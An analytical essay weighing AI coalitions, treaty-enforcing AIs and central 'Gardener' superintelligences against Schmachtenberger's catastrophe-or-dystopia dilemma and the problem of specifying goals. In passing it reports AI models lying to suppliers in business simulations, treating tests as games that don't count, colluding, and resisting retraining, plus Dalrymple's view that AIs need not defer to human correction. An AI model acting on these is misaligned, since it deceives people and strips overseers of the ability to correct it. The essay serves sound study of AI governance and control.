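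The coalition would make most of its money by writing business software. It would also produce public goods such as operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security. Companies would let their AI agents join because it was profitable, and as more companies did so, the coalition would become better at defending everyone against rogues.

A coalition like this has to survive the failure of some of its members. Dalrymple told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that if twenty AIs worked together and each had a one in a thousand chance of defecting on any day, a majority would never vote to defect. This is right if the failures are independent, because the chance of eleven or more defecting on the same day is then effectively zero. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether many copies of one model might fail together. Even if only one in a hundred of each AI's defections came from a flaw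 that made all twenty defect at once, the chance of a majority defecting would be about 3.6% over ten years.

Dalrymple replies that different instructions would probably make the copies diverse enough, and that using models from different developers would be better still. The second option seems much better. Suppose five separately trained models have four seats each, and all the copies of a model defect together once in a thousand days. A majority would defect only if three models failed on the same day, which has about a one in 27,000 chance of happening in ten years. This assumes that the models fail independently, which they may not if their developers use similar data and methods.

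He wants a global council of five to thirty-one centres of power. He thinks the United Nations has too many members to agree on changes to global norms, and a dictatorship too few. The range comes from a calculation he did several years ago, never wrote up and no longer remembers, so he now offers it only as his opinion.

He also admits he doesn't really know how the coalition would start. His best guess is that many people will try things until something works. As an example of what might work, he gives Moltbook, a platform where AI agents could meet. It spread very quickly, but its users didn't gain anything from having their agents there, so many left. Dalrymple thinks a more structured version could pay its members and keep them.

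### Whether AIs make good partners

The evidence about how AIs treat one another is mixed. Labenz recalled a study using the donor game, in which players can give up something of their own so that another player gains more. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude developed norms, enforced them and increased the group's total, while the other models of the time didn't. This is encouraging for a coalition, but Labenz pointed out that AIs that can cooperate can also collude. The game doesn't test whether models would use their ability to cooperate for people's benefit.

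Labenz says Claude has been ruthless in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs, for example by trying to corner a market and lying to suppliers. OpenAI's GPT models behaved more honestly and perhaps made less money. Dalrymple blames Anthropic's training, in which he says the model is told that it is in a test and that trying to break the rules there is good. He thinks Claude has learned that tests are games that don't count. He can't prove this, but if he is right, an AI in the coalition might be honest until it decided that a negotiation wasn't real.

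His hopes also depend on some models already being good. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue from January 2026, he argues that some are aligned enough that they will probably stay aligned as they reflect and improve further. His evidence comes largely from long conversations with each new model, and he admits he can't pass it on to others. A model trained to please people might sound just as wise without being good.

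Rogue AIs may also be better at cooperating than he expects. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 want different things, but they quickly make a deal because each would rather share the future than fight over it. If AIs can make binding agreements, they can cooperate without sharing the same morals.

Armed forces are another difficulty. Dalrymple concedes that a military wouldn't want AIs that refuse to do harm, and he expects military projects to produce very dangerous systems. His remaining worries include a war between two strong and violent coalitions.

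### Which of them would be singletons

Consensus-1 is as secure as Bostrom's singleton in both endings, because its duty to the treaty overrides later orders and the parties can't overpower it. Whether it controls as much as a singleton depends on what the treaty covers. If the treaty only limited the training of new AIs, governments would keep control of taxes, law and territory, and Consensus-1 would use its great power only to enforce that limit. In the race ending, Consensus-1 takes over. In the slowdown ending, the singleton is the American-led world government, and Consensus-1 protects the bargain that made that government possible.

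A treaty can also grow so broad that enforcing it is much the same as ruling. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) changes the story by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors. The scenario's LessWrong page describes its Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence". Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25% of space resources and another to 50%, and has a robotic police force for anyone who takes more.

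An adviser is not a singleton as long as people can do without its advice, but Agent-5 gains most of its power by giving advice. By 2028, officials in the story accept almost everything it recommends, and it has near-complete control of OpenBrain's computers, although it still needs permission for major decisions. The agreement on misuse that Dalrymple favours is much less worrying in this respect because it would leave two rival governments in charge.

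Dalrymple's coalition is harder to classify. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) contrasts "AI monotheism", in which a single system takes all the power, with "AI polytheism". Dalrymple starts close to polytheism, and he welcomes a race without a winner because nobody could then take over the world. But he also hopes the coalition will become stronger than its rivals, and he says some surveillance will be necessary, though not inside people's homes. He puts the chance of a somewhat dystopian concentration of power at 20 to 30%.

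People might also be unable to correct the coalition. Dalrymple thinks the best models now judge right and wrong better than the average person, so developers should stop training AIs to defer to human correction. He expects biological humans to have no power within about a century and doesn't think this would necessarily be bad.

If good AIs are all good in the same way, as Dalrymple claims, a victorious coalition would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, however many AIs it included, because they would share the same basic values. If the claim is false, the coalition is less likely to become a singleton but also less likely to hold together.

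## Schmachtenberger's objection that central power trades catastrophe for dystopia

A Gardener, a treaty enforcer and a coalition of AIs would each need enough power to stop the strongest offender. Schmachtenberger thinks anything that powerful would eventually become a disaster itself. But he agrees with Alexander that rivals left to themselves will keep making things worse, so his objection is a dilemma between catastrophe without a central power and dystopia under one.

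### The argument of May 2023

Schmachtenberger states the dilemma most directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a podcast conversation with Hagens (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023). He begins by comparing AI with other tools. Owning a nuclear weapon doesn't make anyone better at designing drones or drugs, whereas computers help with both, and also with propaganda, banking and designing better computers. AI goes further because it does some of the thinking people use to make all their other tools.

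Technology with both civilian and military applications is called "dual use", but Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use" because he thinks it can "increase every agent's capacity to do every other motive", whatever its developers built it for. Software that predicts how proteins fold may help cure cancer or design a bioweapon. A search through a chemical database can turn up medicines or poisons, and a program that plans efficient supply chains could help a terrorist disrupt them.

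Schmachtenberger says that, until now, the people who most wanted to do harm have seldom been good engineers or organisers, which has kept everyone else safer. AI could supply the skill they lack. It could also speed up legal harm. If AI makes mining cheaper, companies will open deposits that used to be unprofitable, so greater efficiency leads to more extraction (the Jevons paradox). He therefore describes AI as an accelerant of every other risk in the metacrisis, though he also counts an AI that escapes human control as a risk in its own right.

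Schmachtenberger imagines an enthusiast replying that AI could end all this by tracking every externality, meaning every harm that buyers and sellers leave others to bear, and planning the economy to account for them. He answers that a central AI would then run the world instead of the market. Either separate groups keep competing, none with total power, and stay caught in multipolar traps, or a single group absorbs the rest and creates an unchecked "central point of failure, capture, and corruption."

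Each of those words refers to a different danger. An honest mistake by a central system would harm everyone, because no other system would be doing things differently. Outsiders can capture the system, and its own rulers can become corrupt even without a takeover.

His figures for oil suggest how much a central AI would have to decide. In a summer 2022 conversation in *Homegrown Humans*, Schmachtenberger and Wheal discussed what oil would cost if its price covered all the damage it does. Schmachtenberger put it at $10,000 to $1 million a barrel, and thought a computer that sells for two or three thousand dollars might cost a million. He didn't explain how he got these figures, and the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. The AI would have to pick a number, and its choice would determine which industries survived.

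### Why a good ruler would not stay good

Schmachtenberger told Wheal that governments must regulate new kinds of technology before their release. Companies put lead in petrol for decades before anyone stopped them, and he thinks a similar delay with AI or synthetic biology would kill everyone. He also thinks national rules would achieve little, because the effects cross borders. He wants something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but able to move much faster, since a published method for editing genes spreads more easily than the equipment for making a bomb. He admitted that nobody has proposed a body that people would trust with this job. Wheal said that even progressives had come to see any transnational authority as the start of a surveillance state, and Schmachtenberger replied that they were right.

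Schmachtenberger argues that incentives are not enough. Somebody will always have enough to gain from building a forbidden weapon, and once one party has it, the others must build it too or lose. The world therefore needs deterrents, which could range from tariffs to war. But a power that could deter everybody looks like one that nobody could check, and he thinks such powers have a bad historical record.

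Choosing a good ruler doesn't solve this. Malevolent dictators often pretend to be benevolent, and even if a ruler is sincere, the more power the office carries, the more it attracts people who want power. Schmachtenberger points to American presidents. Each party likes to strengthen the executive while it holds the presidency, and regrets it when the other party inherits the stronger office.

Ruthless contenders also have an advantage, because they will do things that decent ones won't. A decent ruler may refuse to fight that way and lose, or he may learn to win and become less decent. Schmachtenberger mentions good kings who put heads on stakes because they believed that frightening people was better for the kingdom as a whole.

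In August 2022 he devoted a chapter to the point, "Benevolent dictatorship doesn't work", in the second of the two interviews that make up *In Search of the Third Attractor*. An AI-assisted summary of that interview, TEO's *The Structural Tension of Global Coordination Systems*, treats "hegemonic AI", world government and enlightened dictatorship as forms of the same mistake. It gives two reasons they fail. Outside rivals who don't share the ruler's scruples outcompete him. Holding power also rewards skill at domination more than wise care, so he makes one reasonable compromise after another until he has reversed his original aim. The wording isn't Schmachtenberger's, but the second reason closely matches what he told Wheal.

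Schmachtenberger had drawn the same contrast in 2021 in *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, where he and Fridman discussed societies that fail through chaos, because their members can't coordinate, and others that fail through oppression, because rulers impose order by force. He granted that imposed order has advantages. He said China had built high-speed railways while the United States had built none, and had brought 300 million people out of poverty. American presidents, he added, seldom start thirty-year projects because they face re-election after four years. He still expected the Chinese system to fail eventually in its own way, and he didn't want to live under it.

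His fullest statements of the dilemma date from those years, and others have since taken it up. The writer Benjamin Life summarizes it as "Flee the chaos and you build the cage" in a passage that the P2P Foundation Wiki reprints under the title *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these conversations yield an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

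1. Technology, and AI above all, keeps raising the amount of harm that any one group can do.
2. Groups that compete with no power above them can't hold back, because those that do will lose.
3. Rewards won't restrain everyone, so somebody must be able to use force against any group.
4. Nobody can check a power strong enough to do that.
5. An unchecked power ends in capture or corruption, however good it was at the start.
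6. The world therefore faces catastrophe without such a power and dystopia with one.

The rationalists who want a Gardener accept the first three premises, or something close to them, so the disagreement is mostly over the fourth and fifth. The first two also need some qualification.

If AI strengthens every agent, it also strengthens police forces, vaccine laboratories and security engineers. The risk depends on whether attackers gain more than defenders, and Schmachtenberger's examples mostly show attackers gaining. He is probably right about engineered diseases, where an attacker has to succeed only once and defenders have to protect everybody. He is less obviously right about supply chains, since a company can use the same program to find and repair its weak points before anyone attacks. He also made a narrower claim to Wheal, that people will use a technology for every profitable purpose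 that regulation doesn't prevent, which leaves room for regulation to help.

He supports the second premise with a historical pattern. When the ox-drawn plough appeared, some peoples who revered the animals they hunted would not beat one all day to till a field. They grew less grain, had fewer children and were worse off in hard years, so eventually anyone with rivals had to adopt the plough. He thinks China absorbed Tibet for the same reason, not because Tibetans had a worse way of life. The laboratories now describe themselves in similar terms. A Cyprus Mail column, *The artificial intelligence crash* (2026), reports that their chief executives say they are going too fast and would like to slow down. The columnist thinks they can't unless they all slow by the same amount at the same time, which would be very hard to arrange.

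Still, "can't" is too strong. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that the outlook wasn't good, but that enough people might see the danger and agree to slow the race. If he thought separate groups could never restrain themselves, he'd have to give up on every alternative to central power, including his own.

### How strong an enforcer has to be

The fourth premise conflates being stronger than any single offender with being stronger than everyone else combined. An enforcer needs only the first kind of strength, and if it lacks the second, the others can still remove it by acting together.

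Suppose two equal powers give an enforcer part of the world's armed force, and the stronger side always wins. An enforcer with between a third and a half of the total would beat either power alone but lose to both together, so it could police each of them and they could still remove it by acting together. With ten equal powers, the range is much wider, because a little over 9% is enough to beat any one of them. The range narrows if one power dominates. If one of two powers is four times as strong as the other, the enforcer needs at least 44%.

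So premise 4 is false as a general statement, and a defender of limited enforcement can use this in reply. But Schmachtenberger has a good answer, which is that the powers can remove the enforcer only by acting together, and they needed an enforcer because they couldn't. Each would prefer to let the others do the fighting, and an enforcer that was going bad could buy off one of them or attack them one at a time.

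The enforcer also has to stay within the range for as long as it exists. If an AI held 40% of the world's force, and its force grew 20% a year faster than everyone else's, it would hold more than half in a little over two years. Keeping it below half would mean limiting its growth, and the treaty would then depend on people noticing in time that the AI had broken the limit.

In many democracies, courts, elections and a free press still restrain a state far stronger than any citizen, which might seem to refute the premise more directly. Schmachtenberger would reply that these checks depend on conditions that might not hold under a world power. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and a state that goes bad has neighbours, whereas Bostrom's singleton would have none. Schmachtenberger's remark about presidents also shows that he thinks the checks wear down even where those conditions hold.

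### Comparing the two risks

Premise 5 depends on how long the power lasts. If an unchecked power has a 1% chance each year of going bad, and nobody can correct it afterwards, the chance that it has gone bad is about 63% after a century and nearly 100% after several centuries.

But the same calculation applies to a world of rivals that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe every year. If the central power's yearly risk of dystopia were 0.1%, its total risk over a century would be about 10%, and someone who feared both outcomes equally should choose the central power. If the two rates were swapped, that person should reject it. Schmachtenberger estimates neither rate. His dilemma shows that both options are dangerous, but not that they are equally dangerous, so a Gardener could still be the safer choice.

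The yearly risk might also fall over time. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves every decade as the system proves reliable and fixes its weaknesses. The chance that it ever goes bad is then only about 18%. Human regimes rarely improve like this, because each new generation of leaders reopens the question of who rules. A machine that keeps the same goals indefinitely might, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it would.

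They would also have to agree on how bad a dystopia is. Extinction can't be undone, whereas a tyranny leaves survivors, and Schmachtenberger told Fridman that oppressive orders do end, through revolt or because they can't innovate. A tyranny that relied on a superintelligence might not end in either way, because the superintelligence could watch for revolts and do the innovating itself. The comparison with past dictatorships, which might seem to favor dystopia over catastrophe, may therefore understate the danger.

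### A third possibility

Schmachtenberger doesn't believe that catastrophe and dystopia are the only possible outcomes. The world must either have a single supreme power or not, but that alone doesn't rule out other outcomes. He looks for a "third attractor", a future in which people coordinate globally through new kinds of collective decision-making with built-in checks. His dilemma is best read as a claim that markets, sovereign states and concentrated government, which have all been tried, could not safely manage the technology that is coming.

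On that reading the objection is less decisive. Schmachtenberger told Wheal that the right control mechanisms would have to be uncapturable and incorruptible, and that they would require something new. A supporter of the Gardener could say that an aligned superintelligence is something new, and that its designers would aim to make it resistant to capture. Schmachtenberger can fairly answer that nobody has shown it would resist capture, but the same is true of his own alternative, which he told Wheal was beyond the scope of their conversation to specify fully.

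The regulator Schmachtenberger wants for dangerous technology falls between the extremes, with global reach in one field and no general power to govern. Since he says humanity won't survive without something like it, he can't hold that every global power to compel leads to dystopia. His objection is much stronger against a system that plans the whole economy, like the one he described to Hagens, than against one that polices a short list of weapons. He still has reason to worry about how long a narrow regulator would stay narrow, since its staff would find new threats that seemed to justify new powers.

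### AI or any monopoly of power

Only the first premise mentions AI. Schmachtenberger made his longest case against uncheckable power in the Wheal conversation, where he was talking about human rulers. If the argument works, it counts against Bostrom's democratic world republic, a victorious superpower and a mob boss as much as against an AI.

Schmachtenberger's objection would also apply to Soares's worldwide ban on training more powerful AI if enforcing the ban took a power that could overrule every government, though Soares denies that it would. Schmachtenberger would presumably prefer the ban to a Gardener. But anyone persuaded by his dilemma has to ask whether each remedy, including a ban, would trade catastrophe for dystopia.

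AI increases the risks of both catastrophe and dystopia. It strengthens every group, which makes leaving them uncontrolled more dangerous, and it also makes control easier for whoever has it. Schmachtenberger told Fridman that Stalin could not have ruled so large an area without trains and modern communications. He added that authoritarian states were already using digital surveillance and machine learning to become more effective, while democracies mostly left the new technology to companies.

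### Whether an AI would behave like a dictator

The rationalist side can reply that a machine isn't a king, but its supporters sometimes invite the comparison. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) uses "an AI benevolent dictator" to describe the image of humanity in the arms of a powerful AI that loves it. The essay connects this image with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems aligned with human values might one day decide how to distribute resources.

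But much of what makes dictators dangerous is human. They may crave status, fear being overthrown and want wealth for their families. They die, and others fight over the succession. An AI trained to care about people might have none of these motives, and it could rule without generals, courtiers or an heir. The outside half of the Rebel Wisdom argument wouldn't apply either, because a Gardener that had already won would have no unscrupulous rivals left to outcompete it. That objection works against a good ruler of one country, which is the walled garden that Alexander also rejects.

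This reply removes several of the ways in which power goes bad. Schmachtenberger still has at least four answers.

By Schmachtenberger's account, good kings put heads on stakes because it worked, not out of vanity or greed. A machine that weighs harms and benefits for a whole population could reach the same conclusion without malice. If it were so far ahead that it could quietly disable every weapons workshop, it would not need to frighten anyone and could avoid cruelty. But it would have to know about every workshop, so gentler punishment would require closer surveillance.

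The need for allies also restrains rulers, since a dictator falls if his soldiers won't shoot. Rose Hadshar, a researcher interviewed by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries to work at human speed will carry over to AI. She suggests that vast AI workforces might let someone get around them completely. An AI that depends on nobody can't be corrupted by its allies, but it also has no allies who can refuse its orders.

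An AI doesn't need a dictator's appetites to gather power, because energy and money help with almost any goal, as Schmachtenberger also told Hagens. This matters little if the AI's goals are good, as the reply assumes. If they are slightly wrong, it will pursue them just as persistently, even without greed.

His best answer, I would judge from the shape of the argument, concerns the people around the machine.

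Once a superintelligence holds central power, ambitious people can't compete for that power, but before then they can compete to own the company that builds it or to decide what it learns. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that markets favour the wrong contenders. People who focus on a technology's promise move fast, earn the first revenue and spend some of it on lobbying. Those who take the dangers seriously spend their money on safety or decide not to build at all, and end up running small nonprofits that few people listen to. If the first superintelligence takes all the power, this contest may let one of the least careful competitors choose its goals. This is only a tendency, since a cautious company could slow down and still finish first if its lead were long enough.

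The contest could also reopen afterwards. If engineers can still repair or retrain the AI, whoever controls the engineers can redirect it. An AI that resisted all retraining, like Consensus-1, would prevent this, but the outcome would then depend entirely on the goals its builders gave it at the start.

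## The objection that no one is fit to set its goals

Even if nobody could capture a central AI, somebody would still have to choose its goals. Near the end of his 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger argued that any list of goals will leave out something important, and that companies and states will build their own narrow aims into whatever they make.

### What a list of metrics leaves out

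Schmachtenberger argues that a machine vastly smarter than people should not be set to maximise economic output, because war and addiction both raise GDP. A planner could add measures of inequality, carbon emissions and a hundred other things, but the machine could still improve all of them by damaging something that none of them covers. He concludes that "the metric set that is definable is not the right metric set."

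This can happen without malice. Schmachtenberger imagines a United Nations hunger agency whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. It can raise that number with fertilisers and pesticides that ruin topsoil, create dead zones in the ocean and kill pollinators. Managers who refuse may lose their funding or their jobs.

Suppose people care about two things, x and y, and the value they get is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. There are 10 units of resources to divide, and an AI measures and maximises only x.

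| Units spent on x | Units left for y | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The AI spends everything on x, so people get 3.16 when an even split would have given them 4.47. If the world was spending only 2 units on x beforehand, the AI's first steps help, and people have reason to be pleased with it at first. Most of the damage comes at the end, which a weak optimiser might never reach but a superintelligence would. Taking the last unit away from y lowers people's total by 0.84, while taking the four units before it lowers the total by only 0.47.

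*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general result. In its model, people value many attributes of the world, scarce resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot maximises a goal that includes only some of them. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will have fallen to its minimum. A robot that keeps optimising any incomplete goal will eventually leave people worse off if two conditions hold. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall very low. How much worse off people end up depends on how far that attribute can fall.

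In the example with x and y, the loss is limited because y can't go below zero and people still get something from x. The loss would be smaller with a longer list. If a hundred things mattered equally in the same way and the AI measured ninety, it would still deliver 95% of the best possible value. But if value were the product of the hundred quantities instead of a sum, an AI that handled ninety-nine perfectly and let the last one fall to zero would deliver nothing.

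Schmachtenberger's claim that a longer list can't solve the problem depends on goods combining something like a product, so that losing one can ruin the whole. Some goods work that way, such as breathable air, but anyone writing a list would include air. The danger comes from vital goods that the list's writers would overlook. The ozone layer was once an example, since nobody who made refrigerants in the 1930s would have thought of listing it. His claim is therefore plausible, though he doesn't show that such omissions will always remain.

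### The same argument among rationalists

Rationalists had been making this point for years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving an AI something like the Ten Commandments. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, he wrote, so even if programmers transferred ten of them, the machine would disregard the rest. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The AI researcher Stuart Russell made a more general claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

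Yudkowsky also holds that value sometimes behaves like a product, in which losing one factor can destroy the whole. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition, and so replays one perfect experience until the end of time. He adds that more than one omission would be this destructive, though not all would be.

The two camps agree that letting a superintelligence maximise a written list would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone could give it goals in some other way.

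One alternative is to tell the AI when to stop, though somebody would still have to choose the limits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought of achieving a goal as keeping many linked variables within desirable limits rather than maximizing one number. An AI that raised x to 4 and then stopped would leave 6 units for y, and people would get 4.45, almost the maximum. This approach should suit a Gardener better than a company because, by Alexander's reasoning, competition is what forces people to pursue the last unit, and a ruler without rivals could stop earlier.

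Another remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the robot to leave everything outside its goal exactly as it was. This prevents the damage in their model, but they admit that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things. It would be even harder with an AI that had to stop an arms race between great powers, because almost anything it did would have side effects.

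In the other remedy, people watch what happens and regularly give the robot a new goal, which covers whatever they care about most at the time. They don't need a complete list, but they do have to notice what is running short. In the example, they would switch the robot from x to y once x passed 5. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world much faster than people can react, or prevent them from changing its goal. If it also leaves the unlisted attributes alone at each step, the outcome in the model is the best possible.

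Those conditions are hardest to meet for systems that would end multipolar traps by overpowering everyone. Consensus-1 does not allow its goal to be changed later, and a Gardener would probably act much faster than people could follow. The model therefore supports Schmachtenberger's objection to a ruler with fixed goals. It gives less support to the view that nobody could safely set goals for a powerful AI, because people who can still correct the AI can make up for an incomplete list.

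### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky hoped to specify an AI's goals indirectly, so that nobody would have to write human values down. The phrase "the tallest person in the room" similarly picks somebody out without naming them.

Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would follow Fred's decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Growing up together matters because people change their minds through contact with one another.

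The AI would have to allow for three problems, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", "muddle" and "distance". Spread is randomness or uncertainty in the predictions, muddle is self-contradiction in what people want, and distance is how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person as they are now. The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's predicted wishes without strong opposition. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who held it, so a firm wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the results were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

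Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Within two days, he decided that rules like this belonged to a possible later stage, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. He intended the procedure only as a starting point, which could be replaced with a legislature or a constitution, or could switch itself off, if that was what humanity was predicted to want.

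In principle, this procedure answers both of Schmachtenberger's objections. Nobody writes a list, and the people who build the machine don't choose its values. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. The procedure also allows for wisdom, since most people would presumably like to be wiser than they are. But it has serious difficulties, several of which Yudkowsky raised himself.

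People might still disagree after reflection. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have much in common today. But Carlsmith points out that, with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. He calls convergence on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Similarly, *Societal and technological progress* (2025) traces the proposal to the assumption that something "true and deep" lies beneath people's messy preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops that assumption and aims for many actors pursuing different goals.

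Defenders can reply that the AI would act only where people agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, suggests that after reflection, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

That much agreement might be enough to end a multipolar trap. In the game between the two laboratories, both would rather have 3 each than 1 each, and an AI that acted only on shared wishes could give them that. But there could be more than one way to end the race. If one treaty gave the labs 4 and 2 and another gave them 2 and 4, both labs would prefer either treaty to racing, but each would want a different one, so the AI would have to do nothing or take a side.

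The programmers' choices also matter more than the proposal suggests. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final outcomes, each best by its own standard. He answers that small things always have large effects, so a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might also change the next billion years. But unlike a bird, a company or government making these choices would have an interest in the result.

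Checking the result would be difficult too. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But he also thinks any good future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today. He imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So a horrified judge couldn't reliably tell moral progress from a malfunction.

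The practical obstacle to the proposal is building it. The Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety, describes it as something to attempt with a very advanced AI only if you are extremely confident that you can align the AI on complicated targets. According to Soares, nobody can align a superintelligence on even a simple target.

*Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation first. It proposes a more modest floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Developers can already check a system's accuracy and competence against the outside world. The floor also forbids benevolent deception, whereas an AI that followed extrapolated wishes might lie to people if it concluded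 that their wiser selves would approve.

Honesty, competence and obedience to the law would be sensible minimum requirements for an AI that enforced treaties, but they don't settle what the AI is for. A system that met them could still help its government win an arms race.

### What builders want and what they train

Schmachtenberger thinks that a superintelligence could serve the thriving of all life in perpetuity only if the people who built it had that goal. Companies are driven by quarterly profits, and governments by elections and rivalry with other governments, so he concludes that groups caught up in this competition "cannot safely build increasingly general intelligences." He says a group that did care about all life might succeed, because it would at least have no perverse incentive.

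Yudkowsky's older answer was that the builders' aims hardly matter until someone knows how to align an AI. When people asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda terrorists wrote one, he said it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. A well-meaning academic's AI would fill it with smiley faces, and everyone would die in either case. On this view, asking whose values the AI should have distracts from the technical problem.

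Once somebody solves the technical problem, however, the question of whose values to give the AI becomes urgent. Carlsmith raises it using Yudkowsky's premises. If small errors in an AI's values lead to disaster when the AI optimises hard enough, small differences between people's values should too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of perfect experiences inside a simulation, which Yudkowsky thinks would be nearly worthless. By this reasoning, giving them control would be hardly safer than giving it to an AI that makes paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than that AI would, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do with unlimited power.

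If he is right, the reasoning behind Schmachtenberger's claim is also weaker. Schmachtenberger says that any group with a goal narrower than the thriving of all life will end up destroying it, which follows only if small departures from the right goal are always fatal. A government that cared mainly about its own citizens, and moderately about everyone and everything else, might produce an unfair world that was still worth living in.

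The claim also assumes that builders pass on their goals to what they build, but in practice several steps separate a company's goals from its model's. The company wants revenue, its staff decide how the model should behave, other people judge the model's answers, and the model learns from those judgements.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how AI developers substitute preferences for values. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. This assumes, among other things, that preferences represent values adequately and that matching them makes an AI safe. The paper adds that current methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed.

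Combining the judgements is also difficult. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that standard methods of turning many people's preferences into a single score can violate basic rules of consistency. An old voting puzzle shows how this can happen. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, so the training method has to overrule one of them, and the engineers make a decision about values when they choose the method.

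The AI may also have partly shaped the preferences themselves. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people both reveal and form preferences when they interact with AI systems. A measure based only on satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has taught them to want what it provides. This problem would matter much more for a coordinating AI, which might shape the outlook of every generation whose approval it was supposed to earn.

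This suggests that a model's values come most directly from the people who write the instructions and judge the answers, and from the method that combines their judgements. The owners' wish for profit or national advantage affects those values only indirectly. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these show what the companies say they want, and the models may turn out differently. Claude lied to suppliers in simulated businesses, for instance, but neither Labenz nor Dalrymple supposed that Anthropic wanted it to.

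The gap could also benefit people. A selfish company might train a model kinder than itself because customers prefer kind models. If Dalrymple is right about today's best models, companies have already built good models while racing each other, which would be a direct counterexample to Schmachtenberger's argument.

Schmachtenberger's claim is stronger as a point about how people use AI. A company with a well-behaved model still decides when to release it, whom to sell it to, and whether to retrain it when it gets in the way. An honest and careful model that finds cheaper ways to run mines will still cause more mining. At least while a model follows orders, its owners' narrow goals can do damage without becoming the model's own. If a superintelligence stopped following orders, its behavior would depend only on what it had learned in training.

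Rivalry could even prevent narrow goals. If two governments had to agree on the goals of an AI that enforced their treaty, each would veto anything that favoured the other. But smaller countries, future generations and animals would have no veto, and Schmachtenberger expects them to be sacrificed when goals are narrow.

### Whether an AI could be wise

Schmachtenberger describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and says wisdom should determine which goals to pursue. He defines wisdom roughly as the difference between what the best calculation on all known metrics recommends and what one should actually do. It requires a sense of where one's own models stop matching reality.

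Schmachtenberger takes the idea partly from two writers. In his retelling, the physicist David Bohm traced humanity's problems to a mind that sees parts instead of wholes, and so thinks it can benefit one part at the expense of another. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, in *The Master and His Emissary*, describes one human capacity that perceives the whole directly, without words or symbols, and another that picks things out according to their use and should serve the first. Schmachtenberger thinks the metacrisis began when the second capacity took over, and that AI develops that capacity without limit.

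It is hard to show that an AI lacks wisdom in this sense. If somebody can say what the calculation missed, programmers can add it to the metrics for the next calculation. Otherwise, there seems to be nothing to test.

There is a middle case, because people often recognise good judgement without being able to define it. Experienced people could give an AI problems in which the official target is misleading, like the hunger agency's, and see whether it notices the harm they notice. Mentioning the pollinators would show only that the AI knew about them, so the test would also have to check whether it protected them when that made its target harder to reach. Even an AI that passed might behave differently once it held power that nobody could take back, and nobody can test that safely in advance.

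Knowing the limits of one's models is easier to test. Researchers can check whether an AI is right as often as it expects to be, and whether it stops to ask when its evidence is poor. Yudkowsky proposed the second behavior in 2004, when he said that a young AI facing too much chaos should call a programmer.

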